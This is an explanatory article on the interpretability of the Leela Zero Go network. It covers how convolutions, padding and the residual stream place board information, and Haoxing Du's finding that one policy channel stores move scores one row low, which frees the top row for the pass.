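# How a convolutional Go network stores the board, and where the storage is not point by point

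## The game, the network and its residual stream

A convolutional Go network takes a position in the board game Go and computes a score for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. The position enters as a stack of 19 by 19 grids, each with one number for every intersection of the board. Dozens of layers then transform this stack, and the grids inside the network keep the shape of the board throughout. It is therefore natural to read each number in an inner grid as a fact about the matching point on the board. Let (x, y) be the point x columns to the right of the top-left point and y rows below it. If a stone stands at (x, y), must the network's information about it be stored at (x, y) in every layer?

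The design of a convolutional Go network makes it easy to store information about each board point at that point, but the arithmetic doesn't require this. In Leela Zero, an open-source Go network, most information stays at its own point, though some does not. Understanding how this happens requires some Go vocabulary and a fairly exact picture of what the layers compute.

### The rules and terms of Go

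Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. Stones of one colour that are connected along the grid lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group, removing it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. A stone's safety can therefore depend on an empty point at the far end of a long group, which makes liberties much harder to compute than a stone's colour.

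An *eye* is an empty point or small empty area that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and cannot legally fill either one first. Players call such a group alive. They call a group dead if it cannot avoid eventual capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

In a *ladder*, an attacker chases a group by putting it in atari on every turn. The defender adds a stone to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the exchange repeats diagonally across the board until the chased stones reach the edge, where they can't gain another liberty and are captured. A *ladder breaker* is a defender's stone on the ladder's path. When the chase reaches it, the chased stones escape by connecting to it or using it to gain a liberty. So a distant stone can determine whether the attacker's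 next move is excellent or terrible.

*Ko* is a shape in which the two sides could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The rules forbid immediate recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Ko therefore links otherwise unrelated parts of the board.

A player may also *pass*, and two passes in a row normally end the game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), which introduced the Go program KataGo, describes the scoring. Each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus called *komi*, typically 7.5 points. The half point prevents a tie. Neither the pass nor the final result belongs to a particular intersection, so both are awkward for a network whose inner workings are all shaped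 like the board.

### Convolutions and channels

Leela Zero follows the design of AlphaGo Zero, the network that DeepMind described in 2017. Its basic operation is the 3 by 3 convolution. To compute one output number at a point, the convolution takes the numbers at that point and at its eight neighbours, in every input grid, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products:

out(x, y) = b + Σ w(k, i, j) × in(k, x + i, y + j)

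Here k runs over the input grids, i and j each run over −1, 0 and 1, and b is a constant. The convolution repeats this calculation at all 361 points with the same weights. One set of weights yields one output grid, called a *channel*. In the largest version of Leela Zero, each 3 by 3 convolution has 256 sets of weights, so each layer outputs 256 channels, or 92,416 numbers.

A point at the edge of the board lacks some of its eight neighbours, so *zero padding* treats every position beyond the edge as a zero. This makes the border detectable in a grid full of ones, but not in a grid full of zeros. AlphaGo Zero marked the side to move with a single grid, all ones for Black and all zeros for White. According to Leela Zero's documentation, this gave Black a slight advantage in detecting the edge of the board. Leela Zero has two such grids, one for each colour, so one of them is always full of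 ones. Because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, later layers rely on the border to distinguish a point near the edge from a point in the middle when the stones around them look alike.

### Blocks and the residual stream

A *residual block* chains two convolutions and adds their result to its own input. Write X(l) for the whole stack of 256 channels as it enters a block. Leela Zero's update is then

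X(l+1) = ReLU(X(l) + f(X(l)))

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The function f consists of a convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution, with a fixed rescaling of each channel after each convolution. Every block has its own weights and so its own f. An opening convolution turns the input grids, which record recent stone positions and the side to move, into X(0), and the largest version of Leela Zero then applies 40 blocks. A convolution from 256 channels to 256 channels has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, so the 80 convolutions in the blocks hold about 47.2 million, which is nearly the whole network.

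Successive blocks read from and add to a running sum, which researchers call the *residual stream*. The term is slightly loose because the ReLU after each addition can delete part of the sum, but each update can still be written exactly as an addition. If g(X) = ReLU(X + f(X)) − X, then X(l+1) = X(l) + g(X(l)), and the stack after 40 blocks equals X(0) plus 40 contributions. At each entry, g equals f if X + f(X) is zero or more, and otherwise equals −X, which sets the entry to zero.

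Two heads follow the last block. The *policy head* turns the residual stream into 362 raw move scores, or *logits*, one for each point and one for the pass. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. The *value head* turns the same stream into one number between −1 and +1, where +1 means a win for the player to move.

In a real game, Leela Zero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which uses both heads to explore possible continuations, rather than simply playing the move with the highest score. During training, the search takes up to 1,600 steps per move. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the outcome of the search and the value head towards the outcome of the game. The question of where a network stores the board leaves out search and concerns a single pass through the layers, from one position to one set of outputs. A single pass is worth studying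 by itself because a 2022 estimate put KataGo's policy, without any search, at the level of a top-100 European player.

### How far a stone's influence can travel

One 3 by 3 convolution can carry a signal by at most one point in any direction, diagonals included. The opening convolution therefore gives a *reach* of one point. Each block contains two convolutions and adds two more, while the addition at the end of the block moves nothing sideways. After n blocks,

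reach = 1 + 2n

with distance measured as the larger of the difference in columns and the difference in rows.

Researchers who examine Leela Zero call each block a layer and number the layers from 0 to 39. The reach at layer l is 2l + 3 points, so layer 0, the output of the first block, already reaches three points.

| Stage | Blocks completed | Reach in points | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening convolution | 0 | 1 | Only adjacent points can matter |
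| Layer 0 | 1 | 3 | A 7 by 7 area can matter |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 9 | The centre point can depend on the whole board |
| Layer 8 | 9 | 19 | Every point can depend on the whole board |
| Layer 39 | 40 | 81 | Far more than the board requires |

A signal must travel 18 points to cross the board from the first column to the nineteenth. After n blocks it can have travelled at most 1 + 2n points, so the crossing takes nine blocks. Travelling between opposite corners also takes nine, because the signal can move diagonally. In the remaining 31 blocks, any position in the grids may in principle hold information about any stone.

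The formula gives an upper limit on reach. A stone beyond that limit cannot have any effect, and even within it a stone may have no measurable effect if the weights along the way are small. The formula therefore gives the earliest layer at which an effect could appear. For example, a number in the middle of the network cannot depend on a stone 11 points away before layer 4. The limit applies only to the blocks, because the heads contain fully connected layers, which combine all positions of the board in one step.

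### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

DeepMind never released the AlphaGo Zero network, so other people rebuilt it. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto launched Leela Zero in October 2017, and volunteers supplied the computing power. The project shut down its training server in February 2021. Its final network has 40 blocks of 256 channels and is well behind the best Go programs. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about two weeks to train on 2,000 graphics processors. According to Wu, it is the same size as DeepMind's AlphaZero, with 20 blocks of 256 channels.

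KataGo, which Wu first released in 2019, kept the general plan but needed far less computation to train. During its main run, the network grew from 6 blocks of 96 channels to 20 blocks of 256, and it overtook ELF OpenGo within 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Two of its changes make it less convenient for studying storage. First, KataGo receives hand-made input features, including liberties and ladders, so a liberty count inside the network may be little more than a copy of the input. Leela Zero receives only the stones and the side to move, and has to compute anything else itself. Second, some of KataGo's blocks use *global pooling*, which sends whole-board averages and maxima to every point. Wu added it because of the "limited perceptual radius of convolution alone", and the reach formula no longer holds from the first such block onward.

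Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020, and the architecture has kept changing. The update log on KataGo's training site lists a convolutional network of 18 nested blocks in 2023, a larger 28-block series in 2024 and a 40-block network with 768 channels in April 2026, both also convolutional. KataGo has since added transformers, the architecture behind large language models, whose attention layers let every point on the board draw on every other point in one step. Version 1.16.5 of the program had experimental code for training them, but according to KataGo's release notes, the engine that plays the games could not run them until version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and the strongest network with a reliable rating is now one of them, kata1-tf3-b11c768. The developers describe the new models as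 stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

This limits how far results from Leela Zero extend. They come from a plain convolutional network without pooling, and the leading open-source Go program has moved away from that design in two steps. ELF OpenGo is much closer in design to Leela Zero, so a finding about Leela Zero is more likely to hold there.

### Why a fact can sit away from its point

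A convolution can easily keep information in place, and it can shift it with no more weights. A filter with a weight of 1 at its centre and 0 at the eight neighbours copies a grid unchanged. If the 1 is on the neighbour above instead, the output at (x, y) is the input at (x, y−1), so the grid shifts down one row and a stone at (4, 4) is recorded at (4, 5). The bottom row is lost, and padding fills the top row with zeros. The other rows are preserved, and a later convolution with its 1 on the neighbour below can shift them back.

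Such shifts are compatible with the symmetry of a convolution. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so moving all the stones one column to the right also moves the activations one column to the right, at least away from the edges. This property, *translation equivariance*, requires the offset between a board point and the position that stores its information to be the same across the interior of the board, but the offset need not be zero. For example, a channel that holds every fact one row too low is still equivariant. Equivariance does exclude a scramble, with the information about one point moved three rows up and the information about its neighbour moved five columns left. Even this exclusion weakens with depth, as signals from the padded border spread inward and allow the same filter to produce different results in different regions.

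Reach is a second constraint on where the network can store information about a stone. At layer 0, that information can be at most three points from the stone, so larger displacements can appear only in later layers.

The strongest reason to expect information to stay at the same point is the way each block adds its output to the residual stream. The block adds its number at (x, y) in each channel to the stream's number at (x, y) in the same channel, so a block that outputs only zeros leaves all the information where it was. To move information, a block has to write it at the new point and also write a negative number at the old point to cancel the old copy. Since the input places each stone at its own point, the simplest option is to leave that information there.

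However, the same additions also preserve information that has already moved. Once an early block has written something one row down, the additions keep it there through all the remaining blocks without further computation. The network doesn't need to move it back before the output, because the last layer of the policy head has a separate weight for every pairing of a grid position with a move, and those weights can undo any fixed shift.

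## Stones and candidate moves kept at their own points

Leela Zero's input stores all information about a stone at that stone's own point. The first convolution receives 18 grids, or *planes*, of zeros and ones.

| Planes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Stones of the player to move, now and in the seven previous positions |
| 9 to 16 | The opponent's stones in the same eight positions |
| 17 | All ones if Black is to move, otherwise all zeros |
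| 18 | All ones if White is to move, otherwise all zeros |

DeepMind included earlier positions in AlphaGo Zero's input because the current stones alone don't show which recaptures the ko rule forbids. Subtracting the previous position's planes from the current ones recovers the missing information. Plane 9 minus plane 10 is 1 at the point where the opponent has just played, and plane 1 minus plane 2 is −1 wherever that move captured a stone. A filter with weights only at its centre can compute both differences, so the network doesn't need to combine information from different points.

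The planes separate the stones of the player to move from the opponent's, so a stone changes planes every turn. Suppose Black opens at (4, 4). White is now to move, so the stone is in plane 9. After White replies, the stone is in planes 1 and 2, because it now belongs to the player to move and was already there one position earlier. A channel that tracks stones inside the network therefore tracks "own" or "opponent's" stones. With this encoding, the network doesn't have to learn every pattern twice, since a good shape for Black is also a good shape for White.

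### Why the network still needs the colour

Apart from komi, the rules of Go treat the two colours alike. Komi is not visible on the board, and Leela Zero trained with a fixed komi of 7.5 points for White. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, wrote the effect of komi as a formula for the chance that the player to move wins:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k)))

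Here α is that player's expected lead on the board before komi, and k is +7.5 if the player is White and −7.5 if the player is Black. The number β measures how settled the game is. In a finished game where the player to move holds 184 points and the opponent holds 177, α is 7. α + k is then −0.5 if the player is Black, a loss by half a point, and 14.5 if the player is White, an easy win. With β = 10, roughly the highest value that Morandin and colleagues consider meaningful, the formula gives the player a 0.7% chance of winning as Black and almost 100% as White. The first 16 planes can be identical in the two cases, so the network needs planes 17 and 18 to tell them apart.

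SAI is a modified Leela Zero that estimates α and β separately, which lets it calculate the winning chance for any komi. A later paper on it, *SAI* (2019), describes an input with no colour plane and reports that leaving out the colour somewhat improved play on a 7 by 7 board.

Wu has pointed out that planes 17 and 18 could equally well be called komi indicators, one for paying komi and the other for receiving it. On that reading, fractional values should stand for a reduced komi. If plane 17 holds the value a everywhere and plane 18 holds 1 − a, the natural interpretation is

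k = 7.5 × (1 − 2a)

and setting both planes to one half means no komi. Leela Zero never met such values in training, so nothing guarantees a sensible result. Wu recalls that people who tried it found that many of the networks interpolated tolerably well. The smaller ones tended to behave better, while some of the later, larger ones gave nonsense. His guess, which he offers only as a guess, is that a larger network has more freedom to do something arbitrary between the two values it was trained on. Modified versions of the program did play at other komis: the forum user Uberdude, in *Experimental LeelaZero*, reported that one of them gave Black a 60% chance at the start of a game with zero komi, which is at least on the right side of 50%. The post leaves open whether that version worked through the two planes.

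### How the border reveals location

The two colour planes also mark the edge of the board, because one of them is always full of ones and the padding around it is zeros. The stone planes mark the edge poorly, because an empty point is zero in all of them, just like a position off the board. Image networks rarely have this difficulty. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), which analyses image generators, notes that an exact zero has probability zero in the images they process. A patch that includes padding therefore reveals for certain which border it touches.

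A plane of ones gives a Go network the same advantage. On this plane, a 3 by 3 filter with a weight of 8 at its centre and −1 at each neighbour outputs 8 − 8 = 0 in the interior. Along an edge three neighbours are missing, so the output is 8 − 5 = 3, and in a corner it is 8 − 3 = 5. Modern Descartes' *How to Detect Edges using ConvNets* (2016) gives a 5 by 5 version for Go that outputs 0 in the middle of the board and between 5 and 16 near the border.

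Later convolutions can turn this into an exact location. A filter with 1 at its centre and −1 at its left neighbour outputs 1 in the first column of a plane of ones and 0 everywhere else. Each later convolution can shift that column one point to the right, marking the second column, then the third, and so on. The network can do the same from the other three sides. After four blocks, the padding can affect values up to nine points away, so the left padding reaches columns 1 to 9 and the right padding reaches columns 11 to 19. Column 10 is identifiable because neither reaches it. By layer 3, the network can therefore in principle hold the exact row and column of every point.

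The same arithmetic suggests that Black's advantage under AlphaGo Zero's single colour plane is small. On an empty board with White to move, the whole input was zero, so the first convolution could output only its constants, which are the same at all 361 points. With Black to move, the output already differed along the border. White's disadvantage should last for only one of the network's dozens of convolutions. Any positive constant survives the ReLU and fills a channel with non-zero numbers, which makes the padding detectable in the next convolution.

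Experiments on image networks confirm that convolutional networks pick up location in this way. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed identical image patches in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a larger image and trained a network to identify the corner. A single convolution with zero padding, followed by a ReLU and a maximum over the whole image, was enough for perfect accuracy. The maximum discards all information about where a filter responded, so the convolution must have responded differently in the two corners. A filter can do this if its strongest response would fall outside the image in one corner and inside it in the other. They then added black borders to move the patches away from the edge. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, could still tell the two corners apart with a border of 128 pixels, far more than the ten steps from the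 centre of a Go board to the padding.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) looked for location information in networks trained only to classify photographs. They froze each network and trained one small convolution, without padding, to predict every pixel's horizontal position from the activations. The correlation with the true position was 0.933 for ResNet-152 and 0.742 for VGG16, compared with 0.012 from the photographs alone. When they removed the padding from VGG16, its score fell to 0.381, although this test is a little unfair because VGG16 had trained with padding. The deepest activations held more location information than the earliest, as one would expect if it spreads inward from the border. A larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concluded that networks without padding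 cannot encode position.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that a network encodes position in its choice of channel as well as in patterns across the grid, so the information survives even when the network averages each channel over the whole image. Leela Zero can therefore reserve one particular edge of the board for a special purpose, whereas a network with no access to the border would have to treat every row alike.

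### Rotations and reflections

Rotating and reflecting a Go position gives eight equivalent versions, counting the original. A convolution applies the same weights at every location but does not rotate or reflect them, so a filter that responds to a stone with an empty point above it does not respond to a stone with an empty point on its right. Leela Zero therefore has to learn each orientation from examples. AlphaGo Zero's training, which Leela Zero follows, supplied these examples by randomly rotating and reflecting positions.

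The resulting network has nearly symmetric outputs, but its inner workings are not symmetric. For example, Leela Zero judges ladders about equally well in all four diagonal directions but has separate channels for different directions. Nothing requires the network to treat up and down alike, so a channel can store its signal one row too low without a matching channel that stores its signal one row too high.

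### Reading moves from the middle of the network

The activations give the simplest evidence that information stays in place deeper in the network. Some channels in Leela Zero hold the positions of one side's stones through the whole network, with each stone at its own point. These positions remain useful to the end because the policy head has to give very low scores to occupied points.

The *logit lens*, a technique from research on language models, tests the storage of the whole stream at once. It takes the activations after some intermediate layer and feeds them straight into the final head, as if all the remaining blocks had added nothing. For layer l of Leela Zero, this gives

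p(l) = softmax(H(X(l+1)))

where H is the policy head and softmax converts its logits into probabilities. At layer 39, p(l) is the network's actual policy. Training fitted the weights of H to the activations of layer 39 and no other. If layer 12 kept the board in a different arrangement, or kept its information in different channels, H would apply the wrong weights to the wrong numbers and output a jumble.

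Even at layer 0, the shape of the position is recognisable in the move scores. On two example boards from the experiment, the highest-scoring points at layer 10 already roughly matched the most likely moves in the final policy. The scores are noisy, though, and closely resemble the final policy only after layer 30.

A second measurement covered 50 random boards from real games and used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

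D(P, Q) = Σ P(m) × log(P(m) / Q(m))

where m runs over the 362 moves. The divergence is zero if P and Q agree on every move. If P is certain of a move to which Q gives a probability of one half, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over the 50 boards, the divergence between the lens output and the final policy shows the same trend as the two examples, with a good match only in the last quarter of the network.

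The lens is weaker evidence that the layers gradually refine a guess about the best move than it is for the claim about storage. One divergence figure cannot distinguish a layer that ranks the moves correctly with too little confidence from a layer that ranks different moves highest. In one chess network, the middle layers do rank the moves very differently from the final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied a logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The correlation between each layer's ranking of moves and the final ranking stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only in the last few. Playing strength followed a similar course. In a tournament between the layers, the moves read from layer 11 earned a rating of 1117, against 2268 for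 the full network. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output ranked a worse move above it.

The middle layers of the chess network still produced recognisable policies, which favoured captures early on and checks later. A final head can therefore read the board from intermediate layers even when those layers favour quite different moves. The two Leela Zero boards on which the best moves stood out by layer 10 suggest earlier agreement than in chess, but two boards are a small sample.

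### Channel 166

The lens mixes all 256 channels, but one can read the policy head's weights to find out which channels carry the move scores. The head's first step is a 1 by 1 convolution that combines the 256 channels into two grids without mixing information between points. Channel 166 has the largest positive weight in one of these grids.

After the last block, channel 166 looks much like the policy, with high values at the points where the network is likely to play. The channel was chosen in a way that made this resemblance likely there but didn't guarantee it in earlier layers, so the earlier layers are more informative. At layer 0, after a single block, channel 166 is already active only at empty points. A stone at (x, y) therefore makes the channel inactive at (x, y), as we would expect if the network stores the board point by point.

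Measuring the resemblance takes some care, because activations have no fixed scale. If two points have activations of 1 and 2 and we treat these as logits, the second move is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the first. Multiply both activations by 3 and it is about 20 times as likely, although the pattern on the board hasn't changed. The comparison therefore converts the activation a(m) at each point into a probability with an adjustable factor s:

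p(m) = exp(s × a(m)) / Σ exp(s × a(n))

with the sum running over all points n. At each layer, s takes the value that minimises the divergence from the final policy across the 50 boards. Such a fit could flatter any channel, so the average of all 256 channels went through the same procedure as a control. Channel 166 came out closer to the policy.

Overfitting is not a serious worry, because each layer has only one factor to fit across 50 boards of 361 points each, and a single multiplier cannot move a high score from one point to another. However, the control is rather weak because it averages 256 channels, which blends stones, edges and much else. Almost any channel related to moves should beat it. Fitting every other channel separately would show how unusual channel 166 is.

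### An additive stream that can erase

Both results depend on the residual stream behaving like a sum. The ReLU after each addition complicates this, but the stack after the last block can still be written as X(0) plus 40 contributions, one from each block, of the form g(X) = ReLU(X + f(X)) − X. The 1 by 1 convolution in the policy head is linear, so its output splits into 41 corresponding terms. Each block's direct contribution to the head's two grids can therefore be measured separately from its influence on later blocks.

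The rewriting is exact but trivial, since any function h(x) equals x + (h(x) − x). A network with no residual connections could be rewritten the same way, but each g would have to subtract everything that came before, and only the last layer would directly affect the output. The rewriting is informative about Leela Zero to the extent that the ReLU usually leaves its input unchanged, so that g = f. There is some evidence for this from ladder positions, where most of the middle layers have a measurable direct effect on the move score.

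Where the ReLU changes the sum, it makes it easier for a block to erase information. In a purely additive stream, a block that clears an entry has to output exactly the negative of its value. In Leela Zero, any sufficiently negative output works. Suppose a channel holds 0.5, 2 and 3.7 at three points and a block adds f = −10 to each. The sums are all negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The net change g is therefore −0.5, −2 and −3.7, which cancels each entry exactly even though f was the same at every point. A later block can then fill the empty channel with something else.

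Most channels in Leela Zero appear to keep the same kind of information for many layers, and some keep it throughout, but occasionally a channel goes blank partway through the network and takes on a new role. A label such as "own stones" therefore holds for a range of layers and has to be checked outside that range. The evidence for persistence comes from inspecting many channels on many boards by eye, with no count of how many of the 256 keep their role. Inspection favours channels that look like something familiar, so a channel with a less obvious pattern could store information about the board elsewhere and go unnoticed.

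The logit lens can't show where a channel stores its information, because the last layer of the policy head can undo any fixed shift. If a channel held all its move scores one row too low from layer 0 onward, the lens output would still look aligned. To see where the scores are, we have to look at the channel itself. Channel 166 has its scores at the right points, and channel 24 looks almost the same but one row lower.

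## Move scores stored one row below their points

Haoxing Du found channel 24 by tracing Leela Zero's move scores back to the channels that supply them. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) reports two sets of scores in the policy head, although one would seem to be enough. One set lies on the board's own points, and the other lies one row lower. This shift frees a row at the top, and the pass score comes mainly from that row.

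### From 256 channels to 362 logits

The policy head is simple enough to understand from its weights. It begins with a 1 by 1 convolution that combines the 256 channels of the residual stream into two grids, which Du calls *feature0* and *feature1*. For c = 0 or 1,

F(c, x, y) = ReLU(a(c) + Σ u(c, k) × X(k, x, y))

where k runs over the channels, u(c, k) is the weight of channel k in grid c, and a(c) is a constant. Every number in the sum comes from position (x, y), so this step can't move anything sideways.

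A fully connected linear layer then reads both grids, which together hold 722 numbers, and outputs a logit for each of the 362 moves:

logit(m) = b(m) + Σ W(m, c, x, y) × F(c, x, y)

The sum runs over all 361 positions in both grids. Each move has its own weight for each of these 722 numbers, so the layer has 261,364 weights, enough to recover the move scores whatever fixed order they are stored in.

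Training used very little of this freedom. On Du's example board, both grids look like the policy, although on different scales. Feature1 lines up with the board. Feature0 has an extra row at the top, everything else is one row too low, and the bottom row of the board is missing. The weights of the linear layer match this picture. Apart from the pass, they look roughly like two identity matrices side by side, each multiplied by some factor, so for most points

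logit(x, y) ≈ b + w1 × F(1, x, y) + w0 × F(0, x, y + 1)

and the layer moves the low scores back up by one row. In the half of the matrix that reads feature0, the diagonal skips one column in every 19. That is the pattern one gets by numbering the grid positions down each column of the board in turn, because the top row then comes up once in every 19 positions and no ordinary move reads it.

The two diagonals contain 361 + 342 = 703 weights, or about 0.3% of the layer. Du cites this near-identity as one sign that Leela Zero uses its parameters inefficiently.

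### The channels behind the two grids

Since the 1 by 1 convolution can't move values between points, the displacement in feature0 must already be in the residual stream. The 512 weights u(c, k) show which channels are responsible. Channel 166 has the largest positive weight in feature1, and channel 24 has the largest in feature0. After the last block, channel 24 looks like channel 166 with every score one row lower.

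The other channels follow the same arrangement. In both grids, the channels with positive weights highlight good moves and those with negative weights mark illegal ones. As Du expected, the channels that contribute to feature0 are one row too low. This offset is more or less necessary, because if a stone is at (x, y) and feature0 has a stray positive score for that point at (x, y + 1), only a negative contribution at (x, y + 1) can cancel it.

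A channel's contribution is its weight times its activation, and activations differ in scale from channel to channel, so a large weight doesn't by itself make a channel important. Channels 24 and 166 are ranked by weight alone, but the ranking is convincing because both channels also look right.

### The free row and the pass

The linear layer has a separate set of 722 weights for the pass. Du arranged them to match the two grids and found that the pass logit comes mainly from the top row of feature0, which holds no move scores. Feature1 contributes weakly and unevenly, with the most weight on the third row from the bottom.

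On a 5 by 5 board, for example, feature1 shows the move scores, and feature0 holds the same scores one row lower. Each position in feature0's top row holds 0.4.

| Row | Feature1 | Feature0 | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 4, 0 |
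| Fourth | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 2 |

The linear layer adds each point's number in feature1 to the number in feature0 one row below that point. The best move, in the fourth row, gets 4 from feature1 and 4 from the bottom row of feature0, for a total of 8.

The scores in the board's bottom row, 2 and 1, come only from feature1, because feature0 has no sixth row to hold a copy. If feature1 had the same weight there as elsewhere, these scores would stay at 2 and 1 while every other score doubled, and the move scored 2 would be about 7.4 times less likely relative to the rest of the board than it should be. The table avoids this by giving feature1 a weight of 2 for moves in the bottom row. Leela Zero must either compensate in a similar way for its own bottom row or have slightly wrong scores there. The weights would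 show which, but Du describes them only as roughly an identity.

Suppose the pass logit gives each of the five positions in the top row of feature0 a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −3. The pass logit is then 5 × 0.4 − 3 = −1. If each value in the top row rises from 0.4 to 1.4, the pass logit rises to 4 and all 25 move logits stay the same. If feature0 had lined up with the board, its top row would have held the score of 1 for the move in the second column, and a high score for a move on the top edge would also have raised the pass logit.

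Neither Feature0 nor Feature1 could handle both moves and passing alone, because Feature0 has no scores for the bottom row and Feature1 has no free positions. Training produced two copies of the move scores and one spare row, rather than the most obvious arrangement of one grid for moves and the other entirely for passing.

### Moving a grid down with one weight

A 3 by 3 filter can move a grid down one row by giving each point the value of the neighbour above it. In the convolution formula, this filter has w(k, 0, −1) = 1 for one input channel k, and every other weight and the constant are zero. The second column of feature1 in the example is 1, 0, 0, 4, 0 from the top, and the filter changes it to 0, 1, 0, 0, 4.

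A residual block contains two convolutions, so one can make a plain copy while the other lowers it. The ReLU between them changes nothing here, because the residual stream has no negative numbers. The block then adds its result to its own input, and this is where the choice of channel matters. If the lowered copy goes back into the channel it came from, the column becomes

(1, 0, 0, 4, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 4) = (1, 1, 0, 4, 4)

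which is two overlapping images. To get a clean copy, the block has to write into another channel, preferably an empty one. The alternative is to erase the original in the same step, by giving the second convolution a further weight of −1 at its centre. The block then adds −1, 1, 0, −4, 4 and leaves exactly the lowered column. But this also erases the scores for the bottom row, which the policy head still needs. Using a separate channel keeps both versions, and channels 166 and 24 fit that arrangement.

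Each block could instead write its updates into channels 24 and 166 at once, using the same weights for channel 24 but one row higher in the 3 by 3 window. This works exactly only if the top row of the original window is all zeros, since those three weights would fall outside the window when moved up. Comparing what each block adds to the two channels would distinguish one large copying step from many parallel updates.

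Storing scores one row below their points slightly changes which stones they can depend on. At layer l, position (x, y + 1) can depend on stones up to 2l + 3 points away, so a score for (x, y) stored there can depend on stones up to 2l + 4 rows below the point but only 2l + 2 rows above it. At layer 0 the limits are four rows below and two above. By layer 8 both limits cover the whole board.

### Writing in the top row only

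Lowering a grid leaves zeros in the top row, so something else has to put the information about passing there. Du leaves open how Leela Zero works out the value of a pass and how the result gets to the edge. The second part, at least, is within the means of a convolutional network. A filter can mark the top row just as it can mark the first column, which gives a grid t that is 1 in the top row and 0 everywhere else. If a channel g has no negative values and none above some number M, then

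ReLU(g + M × t − M)

equals g in the top row and zero in every other row. A block can compute this between its two convolutions. Whether Leela Zero does anything similar is unknown.

The top edge is an inconvenient place to collect information about the whole board, because a point there can't depend on every stone until layer 8, five layers later than the centre point. The delay probably matters little in a network with 40 blocks.

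### The test on rotated boards

Du drew a testable prediction from the weak contribution of feature1. If the pass logit depends more on the third row from the bottom than on other parts of feature1, high activations in that row should make Leela Zero more likely to pass. Predicting which boards produce high activations at a given position is generally hard, but feature1 resembles the policy, so a board whose best moves all lie in the third row from the bottom should produce high activations there.

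Du constructed an artificial position of this kind and rotated it to get four boards, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. Once rotated back, the policy looked essentially the same on all four, except for the probability of a pass. This was two to three times as high on the board with its best moves in the third row from the bottom as on the others. With the rest of the policy unchanged, the pass logit was therefore higher by between log 2 and log 3, or about 0.7 to 1.1.

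This is good evidence that Du read the weights correctly. The prediction was made in advance about one specific board, and it is hard to see how anyone would have made it by watching the network play. But the test used only one position in four orientations, so the chosen board had a one in four chance of having the highest pass probability by luck. The size of the gap makes luck less likely, though we would need to know how much the pass probability varies when ordinary positions are rotated. The effect could also be tiny even if the ratio is large, since tripling a probability of 0.01% gives only 0.03%.

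The experiment also tests only a side effect of the arrangement and does not change the top row. The evidence that the top row is used for the pass move is that its pass weights are large and it holds no move scores. A direct test would copy the top row of feature0 from a finished game, where passing is correct, into the same row while the network evaluates a mid-game position. Because the last layer is linear, the pass logit would change by the sum of the 19 differences, each multiplied by its weight. The remaining step is to measure how much the values in that row differ between positions where passing is correct and positions where it is a blunder.

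There is a plausible reason why training left such an irregularity in place. For a policy trained to match the search by the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the pass logit is

p(pass) − π(pass)

where p is the network's probability and π is the share that the search gives to the pass. Through most of a game both are close to zero, so there is almost no pressure to correct a pass logit that is one unit too high. In play the error would partly average out anyway if the search follows AlphaGo Zero's, which feeds each position to the network in a randomly chosen orientation.

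### Why the logit lens misses the displacement

For each point, the policy head reads feature0 one row below, so the logit lens output looks aligned even where channel 24 stores its scores one row below their points.

The lens could in principle reveal a layer where the displacement is still missing. If feature0 still lined up with the board at some early layer, the head in the 5 by 5 example would read the 4 in the fourth row twice, from feature1 as a score for the fourth row and from feature0 as a score for the third. The lens output would then contain a second copy of each good move, one row too high. Du's lens outputs for the early layers are noisy, so a faint copy would be easy to overlook, but averaging over many boards might make it visible and so show at which layer the displacement appears.

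It is not yet known where in the network the one-row shift begins. Du compared channels 24 and 166 at layer 39, the last layer. The opening convolution reaches one point away, so it could already store values one row low. The shift could therefore begin anywhere from that first step to the last few blocks.

The finding is also limited to channels that feed the move scores. Du found other channels that keep each player's stones at their own points through every layer, and nothing suggests that these are shifted. Among the channels that feed the move scores, those that mark illegal moves for feature0 come closest to a shifted map of the stones. Most illegal moves are on occupied points, so these channels must resemble a map of both players' stones, stored one row too low.

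### Why an edge, and why move the scores at all

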